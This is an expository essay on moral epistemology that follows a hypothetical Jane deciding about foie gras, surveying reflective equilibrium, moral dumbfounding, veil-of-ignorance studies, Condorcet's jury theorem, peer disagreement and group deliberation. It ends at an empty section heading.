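Many defenders of reflective equilibrium never claimed that it would lead everyone to the same truth. Freivogel concludes that more than one equilibrium can be justified, and Scanlon thinks two conflicting views may sometimes be equally justified. A realist can agree, but must add that at least one of the two views is partly false. A constructivist who thinks moral truth depends on each person's own values can accept that both are right. Ties, in which the same values support two different conclusions, are harder for the constructivist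 to explain. He might say that those values leave the question open, as Gloor thinks values sometimes do.

### Comparing notes

In both models people reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that people would agree more if they talked to one another, and tested this in a later paper. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe the test in *Reflective equilibrium*, their introduction to a collection of twelve papers. People could tell others in their network how they had classified each case. The others treated these verdicts as precedents, especially when their own rule and intuition conflicted. The more connections a network had, the more likely its members were to settle on the same principle. But people who follow precedents don't reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

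Two other papers in the collection bear on whether people will agree. Finnur Dellsén defines equilibrium as a state in which a person's credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that those credences best support. This suits Jane, who thinks in credences, but it doesn't ensure that she will agree with anyone, because two people's credences can both obey the laws of probability and still be very different.

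Folke Tersman argues that if Jane finds that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with her, she should stop treating her judgment as a considered one and leave it out of the process. People would then start mostly from judgments they share, so they would be less likely to reach wildly different equilibria. But he admits that the fewer judgments people start with, the more theories will fit them. Jane would have to leave out her judgments about geese and keep the one about dogs, which fits a principle about mammals just as well as a principle about anything that feels pain.

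## Does more careful reasoning improve moral judgment?

Reflection can improve Jane's moral views only if her reasoning can change them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks reasoning rarely changes people's moral views. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that people usually reach a moral verdict at once and look for reasons afterwards, like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the truth.

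Jonathan Haidt's "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story makes it clear that they didn't. Eventually many say that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong, a response psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

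### The verdict first

Suppose Jane hears how a farmer force-feeds geese. According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, the judgment that this is wrong appears in her mind suddenly, together with a feeling of disapproval, and she isn't aware of any steps that led to it. If someone asks her why it's wrong, she searches for arguments to support her judgment. Her arguments may persuade a friend, mostly by triggering a new intuition in him, and he may also come to disapprove just because she does.

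The model also includes two ways Jane could change her own mind. She could reason her way past her first intuition, though Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. Or she could imagine being the goose or the farmer, which would give her a second intuition that competes with the first. He thinks both are rare outside philosophy. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* notes that Greene's dual-process theory, by contrast, allows private reasoning to be a common part of moral judgment.

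Haidt was describing how people judge, not claiming that they ought to judge this way. He also presented the model as a plausible alternative, because much of his evidence came from research outside ethics. One study that did concern ethics was his own 1993 study with Koller and Dias, which asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

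That doesn't show that the feeling caused the judgment. Haidt himself warns against this kind of inference in the case of abortion. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but their opposition may have produced that belief. In the same way, people may feel bothered by an act because they already think it is wrong.

### Did dumbfounded people have reasons?

According to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the evidence for dumbfounding came for almost two decades from a single study of 30 people that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The participants were students at the University of Virginia. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how the interviewer rejected each reason they gave until they stopped offering any. The fact that they ran out of replies to a persistent interviewer is weak evidence that they had no reason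 for their judgment in the first place.

Some of the rejected reasons were also better than the interviewer allowed. Julie and Mark took a risk with their relationship. Although it turned out well, taking the risk could still have been wrong, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely.

Edward Royzman and colleagues offered people possible reasons for condemning the siblings, and many readily endorsed them. When the team excluded those people from the analysis, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. But people sometimes endorse reasons that played no part in their judgment. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's answers. Some participants didn't notice and gave reasons for the opposite of what they had chosen seconds earlier.

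McHugh and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter test of whether someone has a reason. They estimate that Royzman's criteria wrongly excluded people 50 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for their own. *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports that few participants consistently stated, endorsed and applied a reason based on harm.

In the 2023 studies, people in China, India, the Middle East and North Africa read several cases, each followed by three rebuttals of common objections. They then chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Of the 181 Indian participants, 18 percent condemned the siblings but admitted having no reason, 42 percent said they had one, and 40 percent saw nothing wrong. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but it was the least common of the three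 responses. In the Chinese and Indian samples, the average ratings of the cases barely changed after the rebuttals.

Another result from India makes dumbfounding harder to interpret. Twenty-six percent of the participants couldn't give a reason for condemning someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to save five people. An obvious reason is that the push kills him. Some of them had probably condemned the push for that reason and lost confidence in it after reading the rebuttals.

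The philosopher Joshua May defends moral reasoning along these lines in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He thinks people reach moral judgments largely by inference, and that much of this inference is fast and unconscious. For example, they may take into account whether someone meant to cause harm without being able to say that they did. Part of his disagreement with Haidt is about the word "reasoning", which Haidt applies to a mental process only if at least some of its steps are conscious. But May also thinks moral judgments respond to relevant considerations far more than Haidt's comparison of reasoning to a lawyer suggests.

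McHugh and colleagues propose that people become dumbfounded when they have learned to class an act as wrong without ever discussing why, as often happens with taboos. A judgment learned this way could still be true. Plenty of people know that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous but couldn't explain the chemistry. However, they would keep avoiding the mixture even if somebody had made it safe. Jane has a similar problem with any judgment whose basis she can't identify, since she can't check whether that basis applies to geese.

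### Strong arguments and time to think

Experimenters can test how reasoning affects moral judgment by getting some people to reason more than others and comparing their answers. A difference between the groups shows that reasoning changed people's judgments, but not that it made them more consistent. People are more consistent if they contradict themselves or one another less, or if irrelevant details sway them less easily. They could also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

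*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reports two experiments on how reflection affects moral judgment. In the first, participants who began with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than those who did not. In the second, people read about Julie and Mark, siblings who had sex using contraception, along with either a weak or a strong argument in their defence. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, a reason that did not apply here because the siblings used contraception. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had time to reflect.

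That second result would have been more encouraging than a change of mind alone, because people who respond to the quality of arguments have some chance of correcting their mistakes. It still wouldn't have shown whether their moral judgments were accurate. The experimenters decided which argument was strong, and they chose a debunking argument that many philosophers would dispute.

The result also failed to replicate. A 2022 article with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, describes two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time to reflect or two minutes. Among the 347 students in the first, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. Among the 717 in the second, the strong argument had a very small advantage, with or without time to reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry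 in an online atlas of replications, lists two more failed replications. In one, taking the reflection test first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

These experiments tested only very brief reasoning. Two minutes with one argument is little compared with the months Jane might spend reading about animals, so we can't infer from the failures what sustained thought can do.

The kind of thinking people do may also matter. Byrd and Conway found in *Not all who ponder count costs* that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles tended to be more utilitarian. Those who did well on logical puzzles had both stronger utilitarian and stronger deontological tendencies. These correlations don't show that the better reasoners were right about the dilemmas.

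### Thinking about reasons

A refusal to push the man could come from the rule against killing or from a general reluctance to act. The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, separates these explanations by varying whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids the action or calls for it. People who are sensitive to consequences change their answers when the benefits change, and people who are sensitive to norms change theirs when the norm does. Someone who dislikes acting will tend to refuse in every version.

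Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) used this method in three experiments, reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. The final samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, each of whom judged 48 dilemmas. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes the results in a news report, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. In all three experiments, people who had to think about reasons for their choices were more sensitive to norms than people who had to rely on intuition. They were more sensitive to consequences only in the second experiment. The third also included people who thought about their intuitions, and their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way. Differences in how long people took didn't explain the effect of thinking about reasons.

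This is good evidence that thinking about reasons can change moral judgments, and it fits poorly with Greene's view that reflection favours utilitarian judgments. It is weaker evidence that thinking about reasons makes people more consistent. People who did so followed norms more regularly across the dilemmas, but the experimenters did not test whether they contradicted themselves less or were less influenced by how a dilemma was worded.

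The experiments could not show whether anyone's answers became more accurate. Applying a norm more faithfully makes a person's answers more accurate if the norm is good and less accurate otherwise. Ng and colleagues also didn't control which reasons people thought about. Some people may have discovered what they cared about, and others may have chosen a familiar rule because it is easy to defend.

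### Reasoning towards a preferred answer

Haidt's comparison with a lawyer draws on research into motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they already want. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate. Students with strong opinions accepted the evidence for their own side uncritically and scrutinised the rest. People also want to get along with others. In a 1996 study, participants who expected to discuss an issue with someone whose opinion they knew shifted their own towards it before the conversation began.

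However, *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from people's judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. Many moral judgments are about strangers, so people have less to gain from a particular answer. The review acknowledges that moral convictions can bias later reasoning even then. Still, Jane is probably better placed to judge the ethics of foie gras than a friend who loves it, as long as she isn't trying to please the friend.

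Self-interest can influence people most when there is no clear measure of what is fair. In one study, Chinese and American participants agreed that the United States should bear more of the cost of climate change than China. The Chinese participants put the American share at much more than half, while the Americans put it at only somewhat more than half.

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* discusses one remedy, which is to withhold the information that people would use to favour themselves or their group. An employer who never sees a candidate's name can't be biased by it. Jane can't forget that she is the diner and not the goose, so she would have to imagine not knowing which one she is. Rawls similarly proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position.

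Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested a version of the veil in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the footbridge case, some participants first imagined an equal chance of being any of the six people in danger, which gave them a five in six chance of living if someone pushed the man and a one in six chance if nobody did. The experimenters asked these participants what they would want purely for their own sake, then asked all participants whether the push was morally acceptable. Those who had done the exercise approved of pushing more often. The results were similar for dilemmas about medicine, charity and self-driving cars.

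People might have given more utilitarian answers because they were repeating what they had said a moment earlier, or because they were responding to the arithmetic. An experiment with 735 people used a dilemma about a self-driving car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. A comparison group did the same kind of exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. They later gave fewer utilitarian answers than the group with the fair odds. That rules out arithmetic alone, but it is weaker evidence against repetition, because the reversed odds gave people a selfish reason to protect the passenger and they could have repeated that answer later. Huang and colleagues concluded from their full set of experiments that anchoring on an earlier answer couldn't explain the effect.

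A later study tested directly whether the veil reduces self-serving bias. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked Americans during the pandemic whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Before answering, some participants imagined having an even chance of being each patient. These are the shares who found it acceptable to favour the younger patient in the larger of two experiments, with 1,778 participants:

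| Participant's age | No exercise | Veil of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 55% |

Without the exercise, people's answers depended heavily on their own age, even though it is irrelevant to which stranger should get the ventilator. After the exercise, the remaining differences between age groups were not statistically significant, though only 74 people over 60 did the exercise, so a modest bias could have gone undetected. Still, older and younger people contradicted one another less, which is evidence of greater consistency.

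Whether their answers also became more accurate depends on which answer is right. Overall approval of favouring the younger patient rose from 53 to 61 percent, so the truth ratio rose from 0.53 to 0.61 if favouring him is acceptable and fell from 0.47 to 0.39 if it isn't. The way the groups converged is also a little suspicious. If the exercise had only removed bias, we might expect young people, who also had an interest in the answer, to become less favourable to the younger patient, but their approval hardly changed. Perhaps they weren't biased, or perhaps the exercise itself pushes people towards utilitarian answers.

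There is good reason to suspect that the second explanation is correct. Someone with an equal chance of being each person affected will do best, on average, by maximising the total benefit, so the exercise comes close to building in the utilitarian answer. The economist John Harsanyi used this setup to defend utilitarianism. Rawls refused to give the people behind his veil any odds, and he reached different principles. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The findings support it only if equal odds are the right way to represent impartiality, which is a moral premise of the kind Berker warned about.

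People who give more utilitarian answers have not necessarily become more impartial. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views about making personal sacrifices to help strangers.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes other experiments, in which people behind a veil favoured a different principle. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, and those who didn't know their own position in the group more often wanted it to help the worst-off first. In three studies, they were also more likely to keep their choice after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it, but in a fourth they weren't. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno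 et al. (2023) found that the veil's effect on judgments about self-driving cars seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

Becoming less selfish also doesn't guarantee that people will agree. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) predicted that if some people value equality and others value efficiency, reflecting on what is right would make their choices less selfish but more polarized. Before reflecting, people with different moral views may have made similar choices out of self-interest.

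Jane could use the veil of ignorance to choose between foie gras and risotto. If she didn't know whether she would be the diner or the goose, she would surely choose the risotto, since she would enjoy it just as much. But she would also decide against eating a carrot if she imagined that she might be the carrot and could mind being eaten. She has to decide whose place she might be in before she can use the veil, and that depends on how much a goose's interests count, which is what she was unsure about.

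## When is agreement evidence that a moral claim is true?

Jane could ask other people how much a goose's interests count. If most of them gave the same answer, she might take this as evidence that they were right, as she would if several doctors gave her the same diagnosis. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out conditions under which a majority is likely to be right.

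### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for Condorcet's result. Each voter must have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* must be more than one half. The voters must also have independent errors, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, it is

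P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. As an illustration, these are the results for two levels of individual accuracy:

| Voters | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.367 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.156 |

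If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, their majority will be right about five times out of six when each person has a 55% chance of being right, but wrong just as often when each has a 45% chance.

The theorem also assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. Moral realists accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constructivists can too, as long as whatever determines the moral truth was in place before people voted. An error theorist would think a majority that condemned foie gras was mistaken, however large.

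### Are people more often right than wrong?

Jane doesn't know *p* for questions about geese. She can't find it by counting contradictions, because a 60–40 split fits an accuracy of 0.4 as well as it fits 0.6. If she thinks the two values are equally likely, she should expect the majority to be right half the time, however large the crowd is.

Someone may have good reason to think people are right about most moral questions, such as whether to keep promises or help an injured neighbour. But a group can be reliable on most questions and unreliable on a few. Jurors, for example, may usually reach correct verdicts but go wrong whenever a lying witness seems honest. Eating meat is a likely exception in ethics, since most people enjoy it and would find it inconvenient if it were wrong, while the animals they eat have the opposite interest but no say in the matter.

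### One mistake, many voters

A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot courtroom. People making moral judgments often share a religion or grew up eating the same food. If that upbringing misled one of them about how geese should be treated, it probably misled the others.

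Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if everyone is always right or wrong together. If every pair of voters has the same correlation, the effective number of voters is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of voters in a group is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much from one question to the next as the group's does. If the correlation *ρ* between votes is 0.1, the effective number is about nine for a group of 101 people and about ten for a group of a million, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*. A majority of nine independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 would be right 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 101 such voters.

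Even this can be too generous, because the result also depends on how the errors are connected. Suppose that 50 of the 101 believe whatever their tradition says about geese and the other 51 judge independently. The tradition and each independent judge all have a 0.6 chance of being right. If the tradition is right, the majority is right as long as at least one of the 51 is. If the tradition is wrong, the majority is right only if all 51 are, which practically never happens. The majority is therefore right about 60 percent of the time, about as often as one person alone.

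In a very large crowd, far fewer followers would be enough to have this effect. If more than a sixth of the people followed a mistaken tradition, fewer than half would be right, even though 60 percent of the others were. A later version of Condorcet's theorem allows for such cases. It assumes that people's errors are independent only once we account for shared influences, and that those influences help people more often than they mislead. Larger groups are still more reliable in this version, but their probability of being right levels off below 1, roughly at the probability that the shared influences point towards the truth.

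Anyone who ignores shared errors can draw absurd conclusions from a survey. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, about 119 of the 198 ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad. Counting the rest as votes the other way gives a lead of about 40. If voters are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, every vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Even starting odds would then become about eleven million to one that regularly eating mammals is bad. But only about 94 of the 208 other philosophers agreed, and the same calculation on their answers gives odds of more than 3,000 to one against. It is very unlikely that both groups meet Condorcet's conditions.

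### How far do philosophers agree?

Philosophers have spent years on the more theoretical moral questions, so their agreement might be better evidence there. But they are divided over normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The question on normative ethics offered consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which explains right action by what a person of good character would do. Each drew roughly a third of the respondents, with virtue ethics slightly ahead.

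Respondents could favour more than one of these theories, and some philosophers think the theories can be combined. But if the theories are incompatible, most philosophers who chose one of them must be wrong. Whatever process led them to their theories would then lead to a true theory little more than a third of the time at best.

In metaethics, a clear majority of philosophers favoured moral realism, so they agree more on whether there are independent moral facts than on what the most general ones are. This agreement doesn't help Jane much with her decision about dinner, because a realist can hold any moral view about geese.

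It is also hard to say how many independent opinions the 1,785 responses represent. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports correlations among philosophers' views and differences between demographic groups, so the majorities might have been different if different people had entered the profession. Philosophers also read many of the same books, often with teachers who had read them too.

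### Disagreement between equals

Jane may care less about a survey than about the opinion of one friend whose judgment she respects. In 2007 the philosopher David Christensen gave an example in which two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and been right equally often. Suppose Jane gets $43 and her friend gets $45. Most people think Jane should become much less confident in her answer, and perhaps consider both answers equally likely. This is the conciliatory view of disagreement between *peers*, people who are equally likely to be right about the question.

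Adam Elga, who defended a version of this view the same year, argued that the alternative would let people conclude too easily that they are better judges than those they disagree with. Suppose Jane could favour her own answer whenever she and her friend disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right in most of them and was therefore better at arithmetic, without checking a single bill.

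Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view, on which Jane may sometimes keep her opinion. Suppose she added up the bill correctly and her friend forgot the wine. The numbers on the bill still support her answer after he announces his. If both moved to the midpoint, it would make no difference which of them had reasoned well. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence too, so Jane should often give it some weight. But how far she should move depends partly on what the original evidence supports.

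Kelly is probably right that good reasoning can leave someone better justified than her equally talented friend. Jane cannot easily use this, because her friend also thinks he added correctly. Until one of them checks the bill again, the conciliatory view is a better guide to how confident she should be.

With moral questions, a person first has to find out who her peers are. She may know how good a friend is at arithmetic because they have checked earlier bills, but nobody can check his earlier moral judgments that way. She could judge how often he has been right by her own moral views. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions too, so she has no reason to consider Beth a peer, and the conciliatory view doesn't require her to compromise.

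Counting people as peers only if they already share most of one's moral views would let people keep strong moral convictions, but it makes agreement among peers nearly worthless as evidence. If Ann and Beth both judge who their peers are this way, each will find that her peers usually agree with her.

Christensen thinks people should judge each other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. If Jane sets aside only her view about geese, she can still count her friend's views about pigs against him. If she sets aside all her moral views, she can judge him only by his intelligence, his knowledge of geese, and whether he has anything to gain. In *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, McAuliffe and McCullough (2019) propose judging reliability by the quality of people's moral reasoning. They think Joshua May's book on moral reasoning is too charitable to the argument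 that moral disagreement undermines moral knowledge.

This test is useful if someone contradicts himself or gets the facts wrong. But the man who believes in killing at random could reason faultlessly from his principle, and few people would want to move their own views toward his. In a similar case from Christensen, the friend at the restaurant says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Jane can ignore that answer because he is far more likely than she is to have made a mistake. She could dismiss the random killer in the same way, but only by relying on her own moral views, and a slaveholder could have used the same reasoning to dismiss an abolitionist.

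Jane's best option is probably to use moral views that hardly anyone disputes, together with tests that don't involve morality. These would rule out the random killer, but not a calm, well-informed friend who disagrees with her about geese and likes risotto as much as she does, so she should take his disagreement seriously.

### When groups talk

So far, each person has reached an opinion alone, but people usually discuss moral questions with others. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied how people come to agree. They ran an experiment with the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and repeated it at a TED conference in Vancouver. Their main analyses covered 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The scenarios in Buenos Aires included an abortion after 20 weeks, siblings who have sex, and parents who smother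 their crying baby to keep soldiers from finding the family.

Each person rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then had two minutes to discuss it in groups of three and write down a shared rating if they could all accept one. The experimenters told them there was no advantage in reaching consensus.

A group was more likely to agree when the member in the middle was confident and the more extreme members were not. Navajas and colleagues call these middle members "confident grays". Their initial ratings also had the most influence on what the group wrote down. Among groups with similar gaps between their highest and lowest ratings, consensus was more common when the middle member's rating was about equally far from both. This is evidence against a majority rule, under which two members with similar views should have been able to win over the third.

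The people in Buenos Aires also gave private ratings afterwards. In groups that had reached consensus, members at one extreme had moved towards the initial view of the member at the opposite extreme. Groups that had failed to agree showed no sign of this, and neither did 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without discussing them. So people weren't only being polite when they wrote down the shared rating.

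Being halfway between two other views doesn't make a view more likely to be true. If an act is seriously wrong, a group that moves from ratings of 0, 5 and 10 to an agreed 5 has persuaded the member who was right to change their mind. Discussion didn't reliably moderate people's views in the Buenos Aires debates either. A group's average rating became more extreme in 41 percent of the debates and less extreme in 43 percent, although the shifts towards moderation were larger.

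Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared what people say in a group with what they think before and afterwards. Keshmirian's doctoral dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), reports an earlier version of the study. In its first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups read 16 stories in which someone breaks a moral norm for the greater good. In one, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal and eliminate 10,000 jobs. Participants rated every story privately, discussed half of them for up to three minutes each to reach a joint rating, and then rated them all privately again.

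Keshmirian had three hypotheses. If people wanted to look virtuous, the groups would be less utilitarian than their members. If discussion gave people better arguments, the groups would be more utilitarian, and the members would keep their new views afterwards. If being in a group only made it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm, the groups would be more utilitarian but the members would return to their old views.

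The results fitted the third hypothesis. Joint ratings were more utilitarian than the average of the members' private ratings, both before and after discussion, and the private ratings didn't change. In a second, online experiment, people were less anxious during and after the discussion. However, Keshmirian had not registered the stress explanation as a hypothesis in advance. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* also casts doubt on it. In that study, groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no less averse to acting.

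Discussion had the opposite effect in another study. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) asked 119 Japanese students whether to pull a lever that would divert a trolley from five people to one. When they had five seconds to answer, 53 percent said yes. That fell to 44 percent after they had time to think alone, and to 37 percent after about five minutes of discussion in small groups. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they became more reluctant to be responsible for a death. Since all the students went through the three stages in the same order, some of the final drop may have come from being asked a third time.

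In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a similar dilemma to groups of three friends in China. Among young adults, 45 percent would pull the lever when they decided alone and 35 percent when they decided as a group, a drop that may be due to chance. Among adolescents, 77 percent would pull it when they decided alone and 85 percent when they decided as a group.

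In these studies, discussion made some groups more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good and others less willing. We would not expect this if discussion reliably brought people closer to a single moral truth. The studies differed in their dilemmas, methods and participants' ages, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they suggest that a group's conclusion depends a good deal on who is in it.

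Deliberative polls give people more time and information. James Fishkin, who developed them, invites a random sample of the public to read balanced briefing materials, talk in moderated groups and question experts. Participants answer a confidential questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. In 2021 Fishkin and his colleagues reported on a long weekend of such discussions among more than 500 American voters. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on the policies that had divided them most, compared with a control group.

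This is better evidence than two minutes in a theatre that people can come to agree without pressure. But the questions were about policies on issues such as immigration and health care, where people disagree partly about the facts. The participants may have corrected factual mistakes while keeping the same moral views.

### Argument or conformity?

People may agree because they have persuaded one another or only because they have conformed. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In normative conformity, a person goes along with the group in public but keeps her own opinion. In informational conformity, she changes her opinion because she treats others' opinions as evidence.

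Keshmirian's first experiment looks like a case of normative conformity, since people agreed to ratings that they dropped when they were alone again. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports a more lasting change, with members' private ratings closer together after deliberation than before.

A lasting change of mind doesn't show that anyone found a good argument. Keshmirian cites an experiment by Cornwell and colleagues in which people's private moral views tended to follow a majority opinion that was merely announced. In another, by Rom and Conway, people changed their public answers, but not their private ones, to suit an observer. To show that people respond to arguments, researchers would need evidence that better arguments change more minds. The results of earlier attempts, which used the story of the siblings, did not replicate.

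The way public opinion changes may be better evidence. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model of how moral opinions spread. It predicts that positions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness will gain support over time among both liberals and conservatives. If people only copied the majority, it should not matter which arguments supported a position. But this pattern would show only that arguments about harm and fairness are persuasive, and someone who thinks morality is also about loyalty or purity could say that people were being persuaded of the wrong things.

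In principle, Jane can deal with conformity easily by counting ten people who adopted the first speaker's opinion as one person. Agreement reached by argument is harder to weigh. Sharing evidence makes each person better informed, so each opinion deserves more weight, but the opinions then rest on the same evidence, so their errors are less independent. She should ask people what they think before they talk to each other, and afterwards ask what changed their minds. If it was an argument, she can assess it herself. Ten people finding it convincing is some evidence that it has no obvious flaw, though they may all have missed the same subtle one.

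### Whose agreement should count?

Agreement is most informative when people start from different assumptions. If a utilitarian, a Kantian and a Buddhist all condemn force-feeding geese, no single doctrine can explain their agreement. Because philosophers disagree about theory, their agreement about a particular case is stronger evidence than it would be if they all belonged to one school.

Their verdicts may still share a cause. If all three began with the intuition that force-feeding is cruel and, in seeking reflective equilibrium, kept only versions of their theories that agreed with it, their agreement is evidence of one shared intuition. Their agreement would be more informative if one of them had expected his theory to permit foie gras and reluctantly found that it didn't. Even people from distant cultures share an evolutionary history, so agreement among humans can't rule out every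 common cause.

Suppose five of Jane's friends tell her that foie gras is wrong, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. If they reached this view independently, their agreement should move her from even odds to about 7.6 to one that it is wrong. If they all got the view from the same documentary, their agreement should move her only to 1.5 to one, as one friend's opinion would.

She should also ask what each person would like to be true. Suppose a goose farmer wants force-feeding to be acceptable. If it is, there is a 90 percent chance that he will say so, and if it isn't, there is still a 60 percent chance that he will. His defending it is therefore only weak evidence that it is acceptable, with a ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to one. His condemning it is stronger evidence that it is wrong, with a ratio of 0.4 to 0.1, or four to one. On these numbers, one farmer who condemns force-feeding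 should outweigh three who independently defend it.

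## What has corrected moral errors in the past?

John Newton captained a slave ship before he became an Anglican priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about torturing and killing the people he traded. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the slave trade.

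Over the next century, people in much of the world also turned against slavery. If they were correcting a mistake, Jane could find out how they did it and use the same methods to judge foie gras. Anyone who calls the change an improvement is relying on the present belief that slavery is wrong. That belief is as secure as any in ethics, but the general trend toward present views is weaker evidence than it seems that moral beliefs are becoming more accurate. Even if moral views drifted at random, each generation would find that its ancestors' views had gradually become more like its own, and it would probably call this progress.

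### Judging a change by how it happened

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process by which a society changed its norms. If people changed them by learning something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She says people can do this by reducing their biases or through "experiments in living", in which they try a new arrangement and see whether they can live with it.

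How a society changed its view of a practice can give us some reason to prefer the new view, even if we don't know what either view is. We have such a reason if its members corrected factual mistakes, listened to people they used to ignore, and gave the decision to people with less to gain. The Nazis changed minds in the opposite way, by spreading false claims about a Jewish conspiracy and silencing Jews.

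This method still needs a moral premise. Saying that a society wrongly ignored its slaves assumes that it matters whether slaves accept how they are treated, which many slaveholders denied. Anderson assumes this because she thinks moral principles are the ones everybody could agree to live by. On her view, the slaves' refusal to accept slavery is part of what makes it wrong. A realist can treat their testimony as evidence of what slavery did to them. Either way, the premise is weaker than "slavery is wrong", so the argument is less circular than one that starts from that verdict.

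### What argument left in place

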